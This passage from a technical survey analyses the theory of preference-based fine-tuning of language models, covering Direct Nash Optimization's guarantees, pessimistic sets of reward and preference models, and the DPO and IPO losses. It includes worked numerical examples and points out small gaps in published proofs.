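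Sampling from the current policy helps keep the coefficient finite. The target never gives a response more than $e^{1/\eta}$ times its current probability, and Assumption 2 limits the learned policy to $e^{R_{\max}}$ times that probability. With both sampling policies equal to $\pi_t$, the coefficient is at most $e^{1/\eta + R_{\max}}$, or about 20 for $\eta = 0.5$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, but in the worst case it brings back the exponential dependence on $R_{\max}$ that the previous step avoided. Rosset and colleagues expect fine-tuned models to stay well away from that worst case, since fine-tuning seldom changes a model's behaviour completely.

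The last step turns log-ratio errors into total variation. Let $A(y) = \log\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$, so that $D_\pi = A(y_1) - A(y_2)$. For a fixed prompt, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb E\big[D_\pi^2\big] = \mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[A^2] + \mathbb E_{\pi}[A^2] + 2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^\star).$$

The final term is positive because $A$ averages to one divergence under the target and to the negative of the other under the learned policy. Drawing the two responses from different policies helps here, because the expansion would subtract a square if both came from the same policy. Dropping the term and applying Jensen's inequality leaves the averages of $|A|$ under the two policies, whose sum is at least $4D_{\mathrm{TV}}$. (The paper proves a weaker inequality, which is enough for the rate.) Therefore $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 \le \frac18\mathbb E[D_\pi^2]$.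 In the example, this bounds the distance between the target and the uniform policy by 0.164, and the true distance is 0.138.

With the shorter route through exact goals, the theorem becomes

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2\big] \le \frac{2\,\mathfrak C_t R_{\max}^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

An average distance of $d$ can lower the win rate against $\pi_t$ by at most $d$, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the example, the exact target's win rate against the current policy is 5.2 percentage points above 50%. For $\mathfrak C_t = 2$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and a million policies, the theorem guarantees that the learned policy beats the current policy only after about 25,000 comparisons.

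### What the feasible solution space contains

Definition 1 sets no threshold on any loss. The whole class $\Pi$ satisfies it, since the algorithm always returns a member of $\Pi$. The smallest set that satisfies it contains every policy that the algorithm might return on some possible dataset, even an unrepresentative one.

Suppose both sampling policies are uniform over the three responses and $\Pi$ contains the policy (0.06, 0.04, 0.90). With ten comparisons, the chance that response 3 never appears is about 0.0003. If it never appears, the policy fits the data perfectly, and the algorithm may return it, depending on how it breaks ties. With 10,000 comparisons, the chance is below $10^{-3500}$ but still positive, so a set that contains the returned policy "regardless of the randomness" must include this policy for every $N$. Its squared error on new pairs is 0.066, about 40 times the high-probability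 bound of 0.0017. Therefore, not every member of $\Pi_t$, as defined, has small population loss, contrary to the remark that follows the definition.

The theorem still holds because the proof obtains the small loss by minimising over $\Pi$ and taking a union bound over $\Pi$. The proof uses the sets $\Pi_t$ only to specify where realizability, boundedness and coverage must hold. Requiring membership for all data ensures that these assumptions apply to whatever policy the algorithm outputs. It also makes them harder to satisfy, because $\mathfrak C_t$ must cover policies that the algorithm would almost never output, however large the dataset is.

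The version space of Jiang and Xie is a better model, because it keeps the loss threshold apart from the high-probability statement about membership. Following it, we can repair Definition 1. For a current policy $\pi$, let

$$\mathcal F_\lambda(\pi) = \Big\{\pi' \in \Pi : \mathbb E\big[(\sigma(\Delta_{\pi'}) - \sigma(\Delta^\star))^2\big] \le \lambda\Big\},$$

where $\Delta_{\pi'}$, $\Delta^\star$ and the distribution of pairs are those of an iteration that starts from $\pi$. Then define

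$$\Pi_1 = \{\pi_1\}, \qquad \Pi_{t+1} = \bigcup_{\pi\in\Pi_t}\mathcal F_\lambda(\pi), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\log(T|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

If each of the $T$ iterations draws a fresh batch of $N$ comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy $\pi_t$ belongs to its set $\Pi_t$. Membership is no longer certain, but the sets are fixed before the data are drawn, so assumptions about them make sense in advance. After the first iteration, every member of each set has a small population loss by definition, and each set contains the exact targets from the previous one. The sets also shrink as $N$ grows.

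The policies that fit a particular batch perfectly form a different, random set, which lies inside $\mathcal F_\lambda(\pi_t)$ with high probability. Definition 1 merges the two sets, so it cannot give both certainty of membership and a small loss.

### From one iteration to an equilibrium

Theorem 2 concerns one iteration. Rosset and colleagues write that they "expect" its error to add to the existing convergence guarantee for exact updates, but they don't prove this. We can see what a proof would need by repeating the usual argument for exact updates with an error term. For any competing policy $\pi$, the mixture $\bar\pi$ of the $T$ iterates satisfies

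$$\mathcal P(\pi \succ \bar\pi) \le \frac12 + \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_1)}{T} + \frac{1}{8\eta} + \frac{\eta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi^\star_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where the divergence is an average over prompts. The errors do add up, but they are errors in log-probability on the competitor's responses. Theorem 2 bounds total variation, which can be tiny when these errors are large. Say that the target gives the best response a probability of 0.001 and the learned policy gives it 0.000001. The total variation distance need be no more than about 0.001, yet the log error is 6.9. If exact updates raise the log-odds of that response by 0.4 each time, as they do for response 1 over response 2 in the example, the algorithm needs 17 of them to recover the loss. A full proof would therefore need the data to cover the responses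 of the equilibrium policy in every iteration, or some other way to control log errors there. Definition 2 covers only the target and the learned policy.

Even without errors, the guarantee may require many iterations. With the best choice of $\eta$, the two middle terms add up to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_1)/(2T)}$. To guarantee that no competitor beats the mixture more than 55% of the time, $T$ has to be 200 times the divergence. For three responses and a uniform start, that is about 220 iterations. For responses of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the divergence from a uniform start can exceed 5,000, which requires about a million iterations. Starting from a trained model would reduce this considerably. For example, a divergence of 50 would require 10,000 iterations. These are upper bounds, and convergence may be much faster. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that the theory seems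 to require many iterations. Their experiments used three or six, and the practical algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data instead of the mixture.

### The practical algorithm

The practical version, DNO-Prct, replaces nearly every exact quantity in the theorem with an approximation. In each iteration, the current policy generates five responses per prompt, and a stronger teacher model generates a sixth. An annotator model scores each response on a scale up to 6. The algorithm keeps pairs with a large difference in score, adds some pairs from earlier iterations, and trains on them with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.

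The scores are used in place of win rates. Comparing a response with five other candidates would estimate its $r_t$ with a standard error of up to 0.22, as large as the difference in reward between responses 1 and 2, and one of those five is the teacher's response, which does not come from $\pi_t$. Rating also introduces errors. In their independent re-implementation, Tsai and colleagues found replies with fewer scores than candidates and with inconsistent numbering, and discarded those that were unusable. They always listed the teacher's response last, so any position bias in the annotator affects that response systematically.

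The DPO loss treats $z$ as 1, as if the better response were certain to win. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so $z$ cannot exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply both the reward and $\eta$ by a constant $c$, which leaves the target policy unchanged. For responses 1 and 3, whose rewards differ by 0.4, raising $z$ from 0.60 to 0.95 takes $c \approx 7.4$. This widens the range of $a$ into the flat part of the sigmoid, and the exponential dependence returns, now in $c$. By our estimate, the number of comparisons that the slope argument requires grows by a factor of about 180,000. For a pair whose rewards differ by 0.8, half that $c$ is enough, and the factor is about 120. Rosset and colleagues keep only large-margin pairs so that $c$ can stay moderate.

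Filtering has drawbacks that the theorem doesn't cover. The kept pairs no longer follow the sampling distribution $\mu_{1,t}\times\mu_{2,t}$, because selection depends on the scores. And if response 1 always wins against response 3 in the training data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the ratio of their probabilities grows, even past the target of $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$. In practice, the ratio stops growing because the policy class is limited and training is short (at most one epoch on new pairs), so the final policy depends on the optimiser as well as on $\eta$.

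There is little evidence on how good the large-margin approximation is. Rosset and colleagues trained ordinary offline DPO for one epoch and got a win rate of 11.6% with 42,000 filtered pairs and 9.6% with all 63,000. Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum margin from one to five points, which reduced the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The length-adjusted win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. Each setting had a single run, and the number and mix of pairs changed along with the margin, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the approximation. They suggest varying the coefficient of the log-ratios at a fixed margin instead, but neither group reports doing this. They conclude that the theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical procedure.

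In 2024, DNO-Prct raised a seven-billion-parameter model from 11% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo with a language model as judge. Tsai and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, under a different protocol in which GPT-4o was also the teacher, annotator and judge. They caution that part of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's preference for responses like its own. They also cite a test in which a model that gave the same crafted response to every prompt scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. They did not evaluate the uniform mixture to which the equilibrium guarantee applies.

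## Sets of reward models and preference models

The version space in Direct Nash Optimization is a set of policies that appears only in the proof. A learner can instead keep a set of models of the labeller, all consistent with the comparisons, and look for a policy that does well whichever model is right. This applies the pessimistic rule for value functions to preference data. The models may be reward functions, which score a single response, or preference functions, which give the probability that one response beats another.

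### Reward functions and the need for a baseline

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) keep a set of reward functions. Their labellers compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and the reward may depend on the whole trajectory. A response to a prompt is a trajectory of tokens, so the theory covers language models. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model or a variant that replaces the sigmoid with another increasing function.

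The algorithm builds the likelihood set described earlier, whose members are reward functions from a class $\mathcal R$. The threshold is a constant times $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$, where $\mathcal N$ is a bracketing number, which is closely related to the covering number.

The obvious next step would be to give each policy its lowest expected reward over the set, but this can fail badly. Suppose the data compare only responses A and B, and two reward functions fit them equally well:

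| Response | Reward, first function | Reward, second function | Lowest reward | Lowest margin over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Both functions put A ahead of B by 0.2, so no number of these comparisons can tell the two functions apart. C has the highest minimum reward across the two functions, but no labeller has seen it, and it is the worst of the three if the first function is right. The second function gives A and B low rewards only because it shifts both down by 0.5, which these comparisons cannot detect.

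Zhan and colleagues therefore subtract the expected reward of a baseline distribution $\nu$:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\;\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb E_{y\sim\nu}[r(x,y)]\Big).$$

They call $\nu$ a reference distribution, but it is unrelated to the reference policy in the DPO loss. In the table, the baseline gives A and B probability one half each, so its expected reward is 0.7 under the first function and 0.2 under the second. These values produce the last column, and the rule chooses A.

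They recommend taking $\nu$ from the data, for example the distribution of one of the two responses in each pair. The baseline policy has a margin of zero under every reward function, so the chosen policy has a margin of at least zero under every function in the set. If the set contains the true reward function, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline, with no allowance for statistical error.

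### Coverage for reward differences

For a reward function $r$, let $e_r(y,y')$ be the true difference in reward between two responses minus the difference according to $r$. Zhan and colleagues measure the coverage of a comparator policy $\pi$ by

$$C_\nu(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\nu}\big[e_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{y_1\sim\mu_1,\,y_2\sim\mu_2}\big[e_r(y_1,y_2)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

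The numerator is signed, and it is positive when $r$ scores the comparator too low relative to the baseline. Scoring the comparator too high does no harm, because pessimism only requires that its score not be too low. With $\nu=\mu_2$, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu_1(y\mid x)$. The second response in each pair still comes from the data, so a ratio of 20 stays at 20, whereas earlier it could become 400 because both responses came from new policies.

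As with value functions, the learner's loss relative to the comparator is at most the amount by which some member of the set underrates the comparator's margin. For a finite class and the likelihood threshold used earlier, we get, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^\star]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^\star]\;\le\;\kappa\,C_\nu(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{3\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $1/\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. The theorem of Zhan and colleagues has the same form with an unspecified constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ is 5.1. With a million reward functions, $\delta=0.05$ and $C_\nu(\pi)^2=2$, a loss of at most 0.05 takes about a million comparisons. If rewards could range from 0 to 5, $\kappa$ would be 150, and the same loss would take about 870 times as many.

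### Preference functions and the max-min-min problem

A reward function cannot represent cyclic preferences. Ye and colleagues therefore assume only that the true preference function $P^\star$ belongs to a finite class $\mathcal P$. Their policies play a game in which both players pay for moving away from an initial model $\pi_0$:

$$J_P(\pi,\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_0).$$

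At the equilibrium $\pi^\star$, both players use the same policy, so the value is $\frac12$. The aim is to find a policy whose value against its strongest opponent is close to $\frac12$.

The offline algorithm has three steps:

1. It finds the maximum-likelihood preference function $\hat P$.
2. It collects the functions whose predictions on the sampled pairs are close to those of $\hat P$:

$$\hat{\mathcal P} = \Big\{P\in\mathcal P:\sum_{i=1}^n\big(P(x_i,y_{1,i},y_{2,i})-\hat P(x_i,y_{1,i},y_{2,i})\big)^2\le\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)\Big\}.$$

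3. It chooses the policy with the highest value against the worst opponent under the worst preference function:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\;J_P(\pi,\pi').$$

Only the first step uses the labels, because the second compares predictions with each other. The resulting set can differ from a likelihood set. For example, a function that gives probability zero to a label that occurred even once has infinite log loss, but it may still be well within the squared-distance limit.

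Ye and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\tfrac12-\min_{\pi'}J_{P^\star}(\hat\pi,\pi')\;\le\;4\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathcal C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The lost factor of one half, one of the two small gaps we noted earlier in their proof, affects the algorithm itself because the proof that $P^\star$ belongs to the set needs a radius of $2\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)$. By our calculation, the printed bound still holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ if we use the larger radius and a union bound over pairs of functions. For a million preference functions and $\mathcal C=2$, a gap of 0.05 requires about 430,000 comparisons.

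The coefficient $\mathcal C$ is again a ratio of errors, but the numerator takes the worst case over all opponents. The data must cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent, a condition known as unilateral coverage. In a refined version of the theorem, we can choose a single opponent $\pi'$. The bound then contains the coverage of $\pi^\star$ against $\pi'$, plus a term for how far $\pi'$ falls short of the strongest opponent under the pessimistic estimate, so data that cover $\pi^\star$ against a nearly optimal opponent can be enough.

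Ye and colleagues doubt that $\mathcal C$ is small for language models. They cite earlier work in which the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the initial model's exceeded $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) on average. They also measured an average divergence of 456.4 between instruction-tuned Gemma models with seven and two billion parameters, which might serve as the data source and the model being trained. Even so, $\mathcal C$ may be far smaller than the ratio of probabilities, because it depends on the errors that functions in $\mathcal P$ can make. But nobody has a practical way to show that it is small for a neural network. For this reason, Ye and colleagues turn to online data collection, and their experiments test an approximation of their online algorithm.

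### Uncertainty bonuses and version spaces

Pessimism does not require a set. Ye and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that lowers $\hat P$ by a bonus at each prompt. Up to a constant factor, the bonus is

$$\Gamma(x,\pi,\pi')=\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\frac{|P(x,\pi,\pi')-\hat P(x,\pi,\pi')|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i}(P(x_i,y_{1,i},y_{2,i})-\hat P(x_i,y_{1,i},y_{2,i}))^2}},$$

with $\lambda=\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)$. It is large if some function agrees with $\hat P$ on the data and disagrees with it here.

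The version space gives a tighter coverage term than the bonus because it uses a single worst function for all prompts, while the bonus uses the worst function for each prompt separately. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts, with one pair of responses each and ten labels per pair. The class contains $\hat P$ and 1,000 alternatives, each of which differs from $\hat P$ on a single prompt, where it lowers the policy's chance of winning by 0.2. All of these functions belong to the version space, but each alternative lowers the policy's average win rate by only 0.0002, so pessimism over the version space lowers the estimate by the same amount. The bonus, with the constants in the theorem, subtracts about 0.28 on every prompt.

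However, the bonus bound subtracts $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi^\star$ and the learned policy, a term the version-space bound lacks. Neither bound is therefore always smaller.

The version space is also more general, because it needs no estimate of uncertainty at individual points. But bonuses are easier to compute, at least approximately, because once the bonus is known, the game separates into one problem per prompt, whereas the minimum over $\hat{\mathcal P}$ depends on all prompts jointly. Ye and colleagues consider bonuses easier to approximate with heuristics, though the exact bonus has no closed form for a neural network. When their online algorithm required a policy that maximises a similar measure of uncertainty, they used the best of several sampled responses instead.

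### Why covering one good policy is not enough

For rewards, the data need to cover only the comparator. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves in Theorem 7.1 that no algorithm can have a guarantee that requires only this coverage for general preferences, where the natural comparator is an equilibrium policy.

An example of our own shows how this can happen with only two preference functions, one of which is correct. The data compare only responses A and B, each sampled half the time, and labellers are evenly split between them.

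| Pair | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A against C | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B against C | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Always answering A is an equilibrium under the first function, because no response beats A more than half the time, and always answering B is an equilibrium under the second for the same reason. Each policy has a concentrability coefficient of 2, but the two functions agree on every pair in the data, so the learner cannot tell which policy to choose.

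Mixing the responses helps only a little. If the learner gives C a probability of $c$, then C beats its policy at least $0.5+0.1(1-c)$ of the time under one of the functions, and A or B beats it $0.5+0.2c$ of the time. The larger of these rates is smallest at $c=\frac13$, so for any policy the learner chooses, some response beats it at least 56.7% of the time under one of the two functions, even with unlimited data. Without the divergence penalty, the max-min-min rule selects the uniform policy, which attains this figure. Pessimism therefore does as well as possible here, and the remaining loss comes from the missing comparisons with C.

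The difficulty cannot arise with rewards. If A and B tie, they have the same reward, so C must do equally well against both. Unlike a win rate, a reward also does not depend on the opponent, so comparing a policy with the baseline is enough to place it on the reward scale. With win rates, the strongest opponent may be a response that is missing from the data.

Coverage of every policy isn't necessary either. Huang and colleagues obtain a guarantee for an iterative variant of their algorithm under a local coverage condition that is stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than unilateral coverage.

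### Comparisons of long trajectories

When labellers compare whole trajectories, the data can cover each step well but still cover the trajectories badly. Suppose an agent makes two choices between $a$ and $b$, and the data contain only the trajectories $aa$ and $bb$, equally often. Each choice then appears half the time at each step, so the per-step ratio is at most 2 for every policy. One reward function gives a point for $a$ at the first step and a point for $b$ at the second, and another does the reverse. Both give $aa$ and $bb$ a total of 1, so the comparisons cannot distinguish them. The best trajectory is $ab$ under one function and $ba$ under the other, each with a total of 2, so any learner must lose at least 1 under one of them. Zhan and colleagues prove more generally that, with a per-step coefficient of $C$, the loss can stay at the order of $\min(C-1,1)$ however large the dataset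 is. The loss can be bounded using a coefficient for whole trajectories, but that coefficient can be as large as $C^H$ for $H$ steps.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, nevertheless obtain a guarantee with per-step coverage. Their algorithm learns a reward for each step together with a value function and penalises both for fitting the data badly. For trajectories with a numerical score, its loss relative to the best policy in the class is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{C_{sa}/n}$. Here $C_{sa}$ is the largest ratio, over all steps, of the best policy's probability of reaching a state and taking an action there to the corresponding probability in the data. A matching lower bound shows that the factor $H^2$ is unavoidable. Learning from a single score per trajectory takes about $H$ times as many trajectories as learning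 from a reward for every step, so about 20 times as many for 20 steps.

For comparisons, they replace squared error on scores with logistic loss on pairs and keep the same dependence on $H$ and $C_{sa}$, up to constants that depend on the preference model. The likelihood argument for noisy labels can extend a bound on this loss from the sample to the population. It bounds the squared error in preference probability, and multiplying that bound by $\kappa^2$ bounds the squared error in differences between total rewards. These constants may be very large. If total rewards range up to $H$ and enter the sigmoid unscaled, $\kappa$ grows like $e^H$ and is nearly 500 million for 20 steps. Zhan and colleagues show that comparisons of single actions can avoid this growth, because $\kappa$ then depends only on how much the values of two actions can differ.

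The two results on per-step coverage probably differ because their data are generated differently. Ren and Xie assume that the trajectories come from a single policy whose actions depend only on the current state. In the example, such a policy would make the two choices independently, so $ab$ and $ba$ would also appear. More generally, suppose the steps are independent and the reward function's error at step $h$ has variance $v_h$ on the data. The mean squared error in the difference between two trajectories is then $2\sum_h v_h$, so errors at different steps cannot cancel, and a small total means that every step has a small error. If the state records the earlier choice, the policy can produce only $aa$ and $bb$, but then the pair "$b$ after $a$" never occurs and $C_{sa}$ is infinite for a policy that chooses $ab$.

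For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so at the last token $C_{sa}$ compares the probabilities of complete responses. The per-step coefficient is therefore no smaller than the one for complete responses. If a policy raises the conditional probability of each token in a 500-token response by 10%, its ratio for that response is $1.1^{500}$, or about $5\times10^{20}$.

### How these sets differ from a set of policies

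Realizability now means that the class contains the labeller's true reward function (or one that differs from it by a constant) or true preference function. It doesn't restrict the policy, and the theorem of Zhan and colleagues allows all policies without affecting the bound. By contrast, Direct Nash Optimization needs a policy class that contains the target of every iteration, and these targets depend on the policies that training produces.

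For DPO, the two kinds of set are closely related. With $\beta$ fixed, each policy defines the reward function $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the policies with a small loss correspond to reward functions that fit the comparisons. DPO returns one of these policies. A pessimistic algorithm chooses a policy by its worst case over all the models in the set, and that policy need not be optimal under any of them. For instance, in the example with two preference functions, the uniform policy is not an equilibrium under either one.

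This makes the set of models harder to use. The set of policies in Direct Nash Optimization requires no extra computation, because training only minimises a loss. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their max-min problem is computationally hard in general, and they propose replacing the constraint on the reward function with a penalty on its log loss. Each update would then use a response from the current policy, a response from the baseline and one recorded comparison. They report no experiments with this version, which would still require training a policy and an adversarial reward function together. Ye and colleagues assume in their theory that the game is solved exactly.

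Pessimism can reject policies that the data cover poorly. A guarantee that holds for whichever policy training returns must assume that the data cover every policy training might return. With a set of models, the learner can instead score each candidate policy by its worst case over the set before choosing one. The data then need to cover only the comparator policy, or the comparator together with its possible opponents when preferences have no underlying reward.

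## A single offline fit: DPO, IPO and related losses

Ordinary offline preference learning fits one policy to a fixed dataset, once, and returns it, whereas Direct Nash Optimization trains a new policy in every iteration and the pessimistic algorithms search over a set of models. Agarwal and colleagues analyse the single-fit case. They assume that the returned policy's excess population loss is at most $\epsilon_n$ and ask how good such a policy must be.

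### Loss function, base policy and policy class

In their framework, a single sampling policy $\mu$ writes both responses in a pair. The label $\omega$ is 1 if the first response wins and $-1$ if the second does. The margin of a policy is the change it makes to the log-odds between the two responses, relative to a base policy $b$:

$$m_\pi(x,y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{b(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{b(y'\mid x)}.$$

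Training minimises the average of $\ell(\omega\, m_\pi)$ over the policy class $\Pi$. (The first equation in the paper has a stray minus sign before the label, which would favour the losing response.) Many published methods are special cases:

| Method | Loss $\ell(z)$ | Base policy | Added constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ | reference policy | none |
| IPO | $(z-\tau)^2$ | reference policy | none |
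| SLiC-HF | $\max(\tau-z,\,0)$ | 1 | cross-entropy to the reference policy |
| CPO | $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ | 1 | cross-entropy to the winning responses |

Setting the base policy to 1 removes the comparison with the reference policy. Azar and colleagues introduced IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) as an alternative to DPO.

### An implicit version space

The main theorem applies to every policy in the set

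$$\Pi_\epsilon = \Big\{\pi\in\Pi : L(\pi) - \min_{\pi'\in\Pi} L(\pi') \le \epsilon\Big\}.$$

This is a version space defined by population loss instead of empirical loss, although Agarwal and colleagues don't use the term. Like the repaired sets for Direct Nash Optimization, it does not depend on the data, and the trained policy belongs to it with high probability when $\epsilon = \epsilon_n$.

They write that $\epsilon_n$ typically scales as $\sqrt{Bd/n}$, where $B$ bounds the loss and $d$ measures the complexity of the class, for example $\log|\Pi|$. They omit this part of the analysis as "standard". It follows from the uniform concentration argument for a bounded loss, which is not specific to preferences.

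### Proper losses and pointwise realizability

Suppose the first response in a pair wins with probability $P$. A policy with margin $v$ on that pair has an expected loss of $P\,\ell(v) + (1-P)\,\ell(-v)$. Agarwal and colleagues assume that $\Pi$ contains a policy $\pi^\star$ whose margin minimises this loss over $[-R, R]$ for every prompt and every pair. The best policy in the class is then also the best predictor with margins in that range. Without this assumption, a policy could have a small excess loss and still predict poorly because every policy in the class does.

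They also require a proper loss, meaning that the best margin is a function of $P$ alone. This function is $\frac1\beta\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ for the logistic loss of DPO and $\tau(2P-1)$ for the squared loss of IPO. Their definition requires little more than a unique minimiser. For learning preferences, the function should also be invertible, so that $P$ can be recovered from the margin. It is not invertible for the hinge loss of SLiC-HF, where the best margin is $\tau$ for every $P$ strictly between $\frac12$ and 1.

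Pointwise realizability restricts the preferences because a policy's margin for responses 1 and 3 is the sum of its margins for 1 and 2 and for 2 and 3. Suppose response 1 beats response 2, and response 2 beats response 3, each with probability 0.7.

- Under the logistic loss, response 1 must beat response 3 with probability 0.845, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
- Under the squared loss, the probability must be 0.9, as in the three-response example for Direct Nash Optimization. If response 3 also beat a fourth response with probability 0.7, response 1 would have to beat that response with probability 1.1, which is impossible.
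- Under the hinge loss, the best margin is $\tau$ for all three pairs, but the third must equal $2\tau$, so no policy satisfies the assumption.

Agarwal and colleagues concede that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic than Bradley-Terry. The published version of their paper also allows approximate realizability, which means that the expected loss of $\pi^\star$ on each pair may exceed the minimum by up to $\epsilon'$. The bound then contains $\epsilon_n + 2\epsilon'$, and more data does not shrink the $2\epsilon'$ term. In the example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts about 0.725, 0.725 and 0.875, and $\epsilon'$ is about 0.003.

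### The benchmark policy

The policy $\pi^\star$ is the benchmark. Swamy and colleagues showed that minimisers of these losses cannot in general reach a Nash equilibrium, which would be a more natural goal. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, $\pi^\star$ is the exact solution of the regularised reward objective.

The base policy changes the benchmark, although it does not appear in the theorem's bound. With $b = 1$ and the logistic loss, $\pi^\star$ is proportional to $e^{r^\star/\beta}$, so two responses with the same reward get the same probability, even if one was very unlikely under the original model. A class of fine-tuned language models may not contain such a policy.

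When the reference policy is the base, the benchmark $\pi^\star$ retains some of the reference policy's preferences. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss on a pair can still give the losing response a higher probability. For example, if the reference policy favours the loser by 10 to 1 and the target margin is 2, the trained policy favours it by 10 to 7.4. A policy close to $\pi^\star$ is therefore close to a regularised compromise, which may rank some pairs incorrectly.

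### The policy that IPO aims for

IPO has the same target $\tau$ for every comparison. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that a uniform target amplifies the learning signal from hard pairs and damps it from easy ones. This is correct for the loss on a single label. But when labellers disagree about a pair, some labels pull the margin towards $\tau$ and others towards $-\tau$, and the expected loss is lowest at $\tau(2P-1)$. Preference data often have only one label per pair, so in practice this averaging depends on the policy class giving similar pairs similar margins.

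If preferences form a cycle, no policy can have the best margin on every pair, but the squared loss still has a meaningful minimiser. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. Over all policies, the minimiser has margins of $2\tau\,[w(y)-w(y')]$. It also maximises the win rate against a fixed policy minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the divergence from the reference policy, which is the objective from which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) derives IPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the version in which the fixed policy is the reference policy.

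In the three-response example, with $\tau = 1$ and a uniform reference policy that also generates the responses, IPO's minimiser is (0.47, 0.32, 0.21). Direct Nash Optimization has the same target in its first iteration with $\eta = 0.5$. IPO's target is therefore the result of a single step of soft policy iteration from the reference policy.

### From excess loss to errors in log-ratios

The next step uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum. Suppose the second derivative of $\ell$ is at least $c$ over the relevant range of margins. Moving the margin on a pair away from its best value then raises the expected loss by at least $\frac c2$ times the squared distance. Averaging over pairs gives

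$$\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(m_\pi - m_{\pi^\star})^2\big] \le \frac{2\epsilon}{c}$$

for every policy in $\Pi_\epsilon$.

For a convex loss, it is enough here for $\Pi$ to contain the policy with the lowest population loss among all policies, because the first-order terms then cancel on average rather than pair by pair. Pointwise realizability is a stronger assumption, used to make the benchmark independent of which responses the sampling policy generated.

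The base policy cancels in the difference of margins. Let $e(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}$ be the error in the log-probability of a response, so that $m_\pi - m_{\pi^\star} = e(y)-e(y')$. Comparisons cannot detect an error that is the same for all responses, so Agarwal and colleagues subtract its mean under $\mu$, which leaves the centred error $\bar e$. The two responses are independent draws, and their mean squared difference is twice the variance. Therefore

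$$\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[\bar e^{\,2}\big] \le \frac{\epsilon}{c}.$$

(Their lemma omits the factor of two between these quantities, but the final theorem is unaffected.)

### The theorem

To reach the benchmark's own responses, the theorem needs coverage. Agarwal and colleagues assume that $\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\bar e^{\,2}] \le C\,\mathbb E_{\mu}[\bar e^{\,2}]$ for every policy in the class, which holds if $\pi^\star(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ never exceeds $C$. They also assume that all log-probabilities of the policies, and of the base policy, lie within $R/4$ of zero. Their Theorem 3.6 then says that every policy in $\Pi_\epsilon$ satisfies

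$$\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi)\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}.$$

The lemmas in the paper give a first term that also contains $C$, so they do not quite prove this statement. A shorter argument does, and it shows that neither square root is necessary. For a fixed prompt,

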